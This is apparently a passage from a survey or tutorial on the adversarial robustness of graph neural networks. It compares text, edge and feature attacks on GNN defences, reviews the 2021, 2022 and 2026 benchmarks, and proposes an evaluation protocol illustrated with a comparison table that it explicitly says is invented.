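| Dataset | Lead on clean data | Lead after MAYA (texts) | Lead after Metattack (edges) |
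|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| PubMed | 3.9 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Ogbn-products | 18.3 | 18.6 | 18.7 |
| Tape-arxiv23 | 13.9 | 15.7 | 15.4 |

Nearly all of the lead under the text attack comes from better clean accuracy. On Cora and PubMed, the edge attack widens the lead more than the text attack does, perhaps because a model with informative texts relies less on a node's neighbours. The language models may have seen Cora and PubMed during pretraining, but that cannot easily explain the lead on Tape-arxiv23, which contains papers from 2023 onwards, later than the training data of several of the models.

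The relative drops give mixed support. Under MAYA, they were smaller with language-model features in 23 of 24 combinations on Tape-arxiv23 but larger in 20 of 24 on PubMed. Many of these differences are below one percentage point, and each result is an average over only five runs. One large exception is the encoder E5-Large on PubMed, where adding MAYA to Metattack lowered accuracy by another 7.6 points, compared with 0.7 for the older features.

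Rewriting test texts reverses the result. The table shows a GCN's accuracy in percent, averaged over the eight datasets on which Lei and colleagues rewrote 40% of the test texts. MiniLM, like RoBERTa, is a pretrained text encoder.

| Features | Clean | Texts rewritten | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 77.3 | 72.7 | 4.6 |
| MiniLM | 79.7 | 69.7 | 10.0 |
| RoBERTa | 80.4 | 71.9 | 8.5 |

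RoBERTa gives higher clean accuracy than word counts on all eight datasets, but it also loses more points under attack on all eight and ends up less accurate on five. This may be because a better encoder represents the false text more faithfully, which gives the GCN stronger evidence for the wrong class.

Neither test optimised the edits against the model being evaluated. Lei and colleagues also ran TextFooler, which replaces individual words while trying to preserve the meaning, against a GCN with MiniLM features. They then tested GCNs with other features on the edited texts.

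| Dataset | MiniLM, clean | MiniLM, attacked | RoBERTa, clean | RoBERTa, attacked | Word counts, clean | Word counts, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 86.4 | 57.3 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 86.0 | 85.3 |
| CiteSeer | 75.8 | 50.8 | 75.6 | 75.2 | 73.9 | 73.0 |
| PubMed | 89.3 | 63.3 | 88.8 | 86.4 | 86.8 | 86.1 |
| History | 84.6 | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 82.0 | 81.8 |

On Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, the attack lowered the MiniLM model's accuracy by at least 25 points and the other models' accuracy by at most 2.4. With MiniLM features on Cora, rewriting whole abstracts without reference to the model left accuracy at 80.0%, while word substitutions chosen to make the model err lowered it far more. The attack had almost no effect on History, a graph of books.

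Lei and colleagues left TextFooler out of their main comparison because it transfers poorly between encoders. This makes sense for a benchmark that gives every model the same altered graph. But poor transfer does not make RoBERTa robust, because an attacker who knows or guesses the encoder can run TextFooler on it directly.

Edge attacks show a weaker version of the same effect. When Lei and colleagues designed edge changes on a GCN with word counts, GCNs on Cora scored 66.1% with word counts and 73.3% with RoBERTa features. When they designed the changes with RoBERTa features instead, the order reversed, with 71.3% for word counts and 69.4% for RoBERTa.

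## How to compare defences fairly

A common way to test a defended graph model is to compute an attack on an ordinary GCN and then apply the altered graph to the defended model. This transferred attack can fail simply because it exploits weaknesses that the defended model does not have. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence's design, weights and preprocessing, and searches for changes that get past the defence.

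### The 2022 re-test

Mujkanovic and colleagues measured the difference in 2022. They sorted 49 published defences by type and chose seven, usually the most cited of each type, before running any experiments. Earlier sections describe GCNJaccard, GCN-SVD, RGCN and GNNGuard. Of the other three, ProGNN learns a cleaner adjacency matrix during training, GRAND trains on copies of the graph in which random nodes have blank features, and Soft-Median-GDC replaces the weighted average in message passing with an approximate median.

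"Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?" tests each defence with an edge attack designed for it, on Cora-ML and Citeseer over five data splits. It also retunes every defence, and the undefended GCN, to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy, so that poor settings cannot explain a failure. At each attack budget, it records the lowest accuracy that any attack reached, including attacks built for the other defences.

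Adaptive attacks lowered robustness, measured by the area under the accuracy curves, by 40% on average compared with transferred attacks. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well as it did. GCN-SVD's accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% when the attacker changed 2% of the edges. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some of their advantage in some settings.

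Mujkanovic and colleagues also found that models with higher clean accuracy were more robust, and concluded that there is no trade-off between the two. Part of this pattern follows from how they measured robustness, because the area under the accuracy curve includes its starting point, which is clean accuracy.

### Building an attack for one defence

Nettack wastes much of its budget on edges that GCN-SVD's low-rank approximation of A removes, and gradients through the decomposition are unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore estimated how much of each edge change would survive. If P is the projection onto the directions that the approximation keeps, the weight for an edge between nodes i and j is

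W_ij = (P_ii + P_jj) / 2

To estimate the approximation of A + δA, the attack adds δA ∘ W to the approximation of A, where ∘ multiplies matching entries. An edge with P_ii = 0.9 and P_jj = 0.1 counts as half an edge. This estimate has usable gradients, so the attack can search for edges that matter after the approximation. The final test applies those edges to the unmodified defence.

The first working version of this attack took about three days to develop, and the one against GCNJaccard took half an hour. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a defence should make a reasonable effort to break it.

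"Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?" published its altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A defence that loses its advantage over an undefended model on any of these graphs is not robust, but passing is only weak evidence of robustness. For example, GCN-SVD would have partly passed if the test had left out the graphs designed to attack it.

### What the re-test found about features

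Few of the 49 defences address feature attacks. Among the seven in the re-test, only GCN-SVD does so deliberately, by applying its low-rank approximation to X as well as A. Its developers tested this only against Nettack, which mostly changes edges. In preliminary experiments, Mujkanovic and colleagues found no considerable gain in robustness over an undefended GCN, even under feature attacks that were not adapted to the defence, so they saw little merit in building an adaptive attack.

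A low-rank approximation of X should remove most random noise, but a model trained on the approximated features can use only the directions that the approximation keeps. If those directions stay fixed, the most damaging real-valued change lies entirely within them, so the approximation removes none of it.

The usual baseline for edge attacks is a plain network that ignores the edges. This baseline is unsuitable for feature attacks, which can cause errors in that network too, so Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest label propagation instead.

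### The 2021 benchmark

*Graph Robustness Benchmark* covers seven GNNs, five defences and twelve attacks on five graphs, the largest with 659,574 nodes. Its attackers act after training and do not know the victim model. They may change edges or inject new nodes, whose features they choose within a fixed range. They may not change the features of existing nodes, so the benchmark includes no feature attacks as defined here.

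A comparison should use each defence's accuracy under the strongest attack instead of an average over attacks, because an attacker who can run the strongest attack has no reason to use a weaker one. In the benchmark's results for low-degree nodes of a large academic network, a GAT had 59.9% accuracy without an attack, 57.5% after random node injection and 42.4% after the strongest injection attack, TDGIA. Weaker attacks raised the GAT's weighted score to 47.5%, even though the benchmark gives about two-thirds of the weight to the worst result.

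An adversarially trained GAT stayed at 59.5% under TDGIA. Adversarial training and layer normalisation, which rescales each node's vector, did better than defences designed specifically for graphs. But the strongest attacks were generated using a surrogate model, so an adaptive attack could change that ranking.

The benchmark also puts all features on a common scale by standardising them and applying (2/π) arctan. A value one standard deviation above the mean becomes 0.5, and one ten standard deviations above it becomes 0.94. This gives injected nodes a sensible range, but it would distort a budget for changes to existing features. With a limit of 0.1 on the transformed scale, an attacker could move a value at the mean by only 0.16 standard deviations, but could lower a value from ten standard deviations above the mean to 3.8 above it.

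### The 2026 benchmark

In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (May 2026), Ngo, Alom and colleagues re-evaluated six published attacks and a naive baseline of their own on six graphs. They did more than 453,000 training runs, about 78% of them for tuning. They used five data splits with three runs each on every graph except the largest, which had one split. They chose each model's settings by its accuracy on clean validation data before any attack.

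Each attack could change between one and five edges to mislead a single target node. Most earlier studies followed Nettack's selection of targets: ten nodes that the model classifies with high confidence, ten with low confidence and 20 at random. Ngo and colleagues used 50 targets, including the ten correctly classified nodes with the most neighbours and the ten with the fewest. Including nodes chosen by degree lowered the share of misled targets by an average of 9.8 percentage points. For one attack on a GCN on PubMed, the difference was 26.3 points.

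A fixed budget explains at least part of why well-connected nodes appear inherently more robust, since five edges are a small share of the links of a node with 100 neighbours. For attacks on single nodes, Mujkanovic and colleagues set the budget in proportion to the target's degree. They found that attacks on the whole test set affected nodes of all degrees about equally. A non-targeted feature test avoids the choice of targets by counting every test node, but it must still specify which nodes the attacker may alter.

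Tuning the victim model changed the share of misled targets by 5.2 percentage points on average and by about 20 in extreme cases. Tuned models were generally easier to attack on Cora and Citeseer but sometimes harder on PubMed.

Ngo and colleagues also tuned the methods unevenly, trying 2,187 settings for the GCN, 4,374 for GRAND, 27 for GCORN and six for GCNJaccard. The defences GCORN and RUNG exceeded the time limit on PubMed, so their averages cover fewer graphs than those of other defences.

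### How the naive baseline did

The baseline, L¹D-RND, uses no gradients and no surrogate model. At each step it randomly adds or removes an edge. To add one, it samples some nodes and links the target to the one with the most neighbours. To remove one, it samples the target's neighbours and cuts the link to the one whose features, added to those of its own neighbours, have the largest total size.

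One attack was the weakest overall against undefended models on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. With one change, it misled a GCN on 13.2% of Cora targets, compared with 32.1% for the best attack. Against defended models on the same graphs, however, it did the most damage of any attack in 37 of 90 comparisons.

Averaging results across attacks and graphs can hide a defence's weakness. Five changes misled GRAND on 40.9% of targets when averaged over all seven attacks and three graphs, but the unoptimised baseline alone misled it on 72.0% of targets on Cora. When a method without optimisation beats optimised attacks, those attacks are too weak to show that the defence works. Every feature test should therefore include a few crude attacks, such as swapping feature vectors between nodes or replacing them with those of well-connected nodes.

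GNNGuard had the best results on the three citation networks. On Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages often belong to different classes, every edge attack failed on every target because GNNGuard had deleted all the edges. Without edges, it works as an ordinary neural network that classifies each page from that page's features alone, so neighbours would not dilute the effect of a feature attack.

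Ngo and colleagues also report "feature attack" variants, but only against undefended models, and these variants probably changed edges too. On Cora, five changes by Nettack misled a GCN on 63.3% of targets in the feature test and 63.7% in the edge test. In the experiment by Mafi and colleagues, flipping five words per target misled only 23% of targets. The 2026 benchmark therefore provides little evidence about attacks on features alone.

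### Should the attacker know the defence?

Ngo and colleagues leave out most adaptive attacks because they want to model practical situations where neither side knows the other's method. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* makes a similar choice on the grounds that organisations usually train their models in advance and deploy them in secret. On this view, an attacker with perfect knowledge is unrealistic, and a defence that only such an attacker can beat may still be useful.

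Mujkanovic and colleagues regard adaptive attacks as the gold standard. Surviving a transferred attack shows only that a defence handles one narrow set of changes, while a defence that survives an informed attacker is less likely to have a weakness that others will find. They accept that transferred attacks are also relevant, since real attackers rarely know everything.

The case for keeping a defence secret from attackers is weaker than it looks. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* itself cites Kerckhoffs' principle, that a security system should not depend on keeping its design secret, and accepts that a defence cannot stay completely secret. It therefore tests each defence against many attacks, but none of the attackers knows which defence they face.

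Pretrained graph models are even less likely to be secret, because developers often publish the weights. An attacker who downloads the same encoder lacks only the small part that the user trained on the target graph. A transferred attack better represents a first attempt against a bank's private GCN, although the bank's decisions to block or accept accounts give attackers feedback for the next attempt.

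Ngo and colleagues compared adaptive and transferred versions of one attack, PR-BCD, on two defences and found little difference. In some cases the adaptive version did worse. With two edge changes on Cora, it misled RGCN on 49.3% of targets, while the transferred version misled it on 58.0%. An attacker who knows the defence can also use the transferred changes, so this result suggests that the adaptive attack searched poorly, not that knowing the defence has limited value.

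Both kinds of attack are worth reporting, but only a strong adaptive attack or a certificate can support the claim that a defence is robust to the worst change within a budget.

### A protocol for feature attacks

A comparison of pretrained and standard models should give every model the same support set. It should also include a second version of the standard model, trained with enough extra labels to match the pretrained model's clean accuracy. Without this second version, a pretrained model's better use of scarce labels can be mistaken for robustness, as may have happened in the test of SA²GFM.

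Each model should get the same computing time for tuning, and the paper should report the number of settings tried for each. In a five-shot test on Cora, a validation set of 500 labelled papers would be 14 times as large as the support set, so choosing settings on it would defeat the purpose of testing with few labels. Experimenters can instead tune on other graphs and fix the settings before using the target graph.

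Every table should include clean accuracy on the same splits as the attacks and, for each budget, the length of the change relative to the length of the original feature vector. A ratio of 0.1 suits dense embeddings but is too small to change even one whole word on Cora. In an 18-word paper, flipping one word gives a ratio of 0.24, flipping two gives 0.33 and flipping five gives 0.53. Binary datasets therefore need their own budgets, stated as both counts and ratios.

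A comparison should include at least one graph with 0/1 word features, one with dense numerical features, and one with features that the experimenters can recompute from edited text, because results on one kind may not carry over to another. For example, Mafi and colleagues report gains on binary-feature benchmarks from SepAT, a method that trains a model against their closed-form feature attack. Those results do not show whether SepAT would help as much with dense features.

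At each budget, the experimenters run an optimised attack and, as a control, a random perturbation of the same length. Random noise this small usually has no effect, so they run a separate noise test at larger ratios. All models receive the same noisy features on the same splits, and the paper reports paired differences between models.

The optimised attack has to suit each defence:

- If the defence deletes edges between dissimilar nodes, the attack replaces the cut-off with a smooth function. Its gradient then shows which feature changes would make the defence cut useful edges.
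- If the defence uses random sampling, the attack averages gradients over many draws, as Kumar and Mishra did for smoothing on GraphAny.
- If the defence projects the features with SVD, the attack can hold the directions fixed while computing gradients, then run the full pipeline to measure accuracy.
- If the attacker alters the support set, the gradient has to pass through the adaptation steps, because the altered examples change what the model learns.

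Three checks can expose a failed attack. Accuracy should not rise as the budget grows. The adaptive attack should do at least as much damage as the transferred attack and the random control. Accuracy should fall close to zero when the budget is effectively unlimited, unless the model ignores the features. If an attack fails the first or second check, the experimenters can keep the most damaging result from all attacks within the budget while they look for the fault.

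The full comparison is feasible on graphs the size of Cora. Three models, five budgets, 20 splits and three graphs require 900 optimised attacks. At two minutes each, the upper end of the range Kumar and Mishra report, the attacks take 30 hours on one machine.

### An invented comparison

The table applies part of this protocol to one graph with dense features. All the numbers are invented. The three models are a standard GCN, an adversarially trained GCN and a pretrained model with a filter that removes unusual feature values. Each accuracy is an average over the same 20 splits, and label propagation scores 42% on this graph.

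| Test | Length relative to features | GCN | Adversarially trained GCN | Pretrained model with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 70% | 67% | 78% |
| Random noise | 1 | 52% | 55% | 70% |
| Random control | 0.1 | 70% | 67% | 78% |
| Attack computed on the GCN | 0.1 | 38% | 56% | 66% |
| Adaptive attack | 0.02 | 62% | 64% | 69% |
| Adaptive attack | 0.05 | 51% | 58% | 52% |
| Adaptive attack | 0.1 | 38% | 49% | 31% |

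A paper that reported only random noise and the transferred attack would rank the pretrained model first by a wide margin. Under noise, it leads the GCN by 18 points, but it already leads by eight on clean data. Under the transferred attack, it leads by 28 points because the filter removes changes designed for a model without a filter.

The adaptive attack at 0.1 reverses the ranking, moving the pretrained model from first place to last. Only the adversarially trained GCN still beats label propagation. Random control perturbations of the same length have no effect, so the damage comes from the attack's choice of direction.

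The full curve shows when each model is the better choice. By linear interpolation, the pretrained model leads the adversarially trained GCN until the ratio reaches about 0.034. The pretrained model is therefore better for a user who expects only accidental errors or very small deliberate changes, and the adversarially trained GCN is better if attackers can make larger changes.

Averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.1, accuracy under adaptive attack is 58.2% for the adversarially trained GCN, 53.6% for the pretrained model and 52.4% for the plain GCN. The pretrained model comes second because its high accuracy at small budgets offsets its sharp drop at large ones.

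Its one-point lead over the plain GCN at 0.05 is too small to show which does better there if the margin of error is about two points, as in the earlier example of 20 paired runs. At 0.1, the GCN's seven-point lead is well outside that margin.
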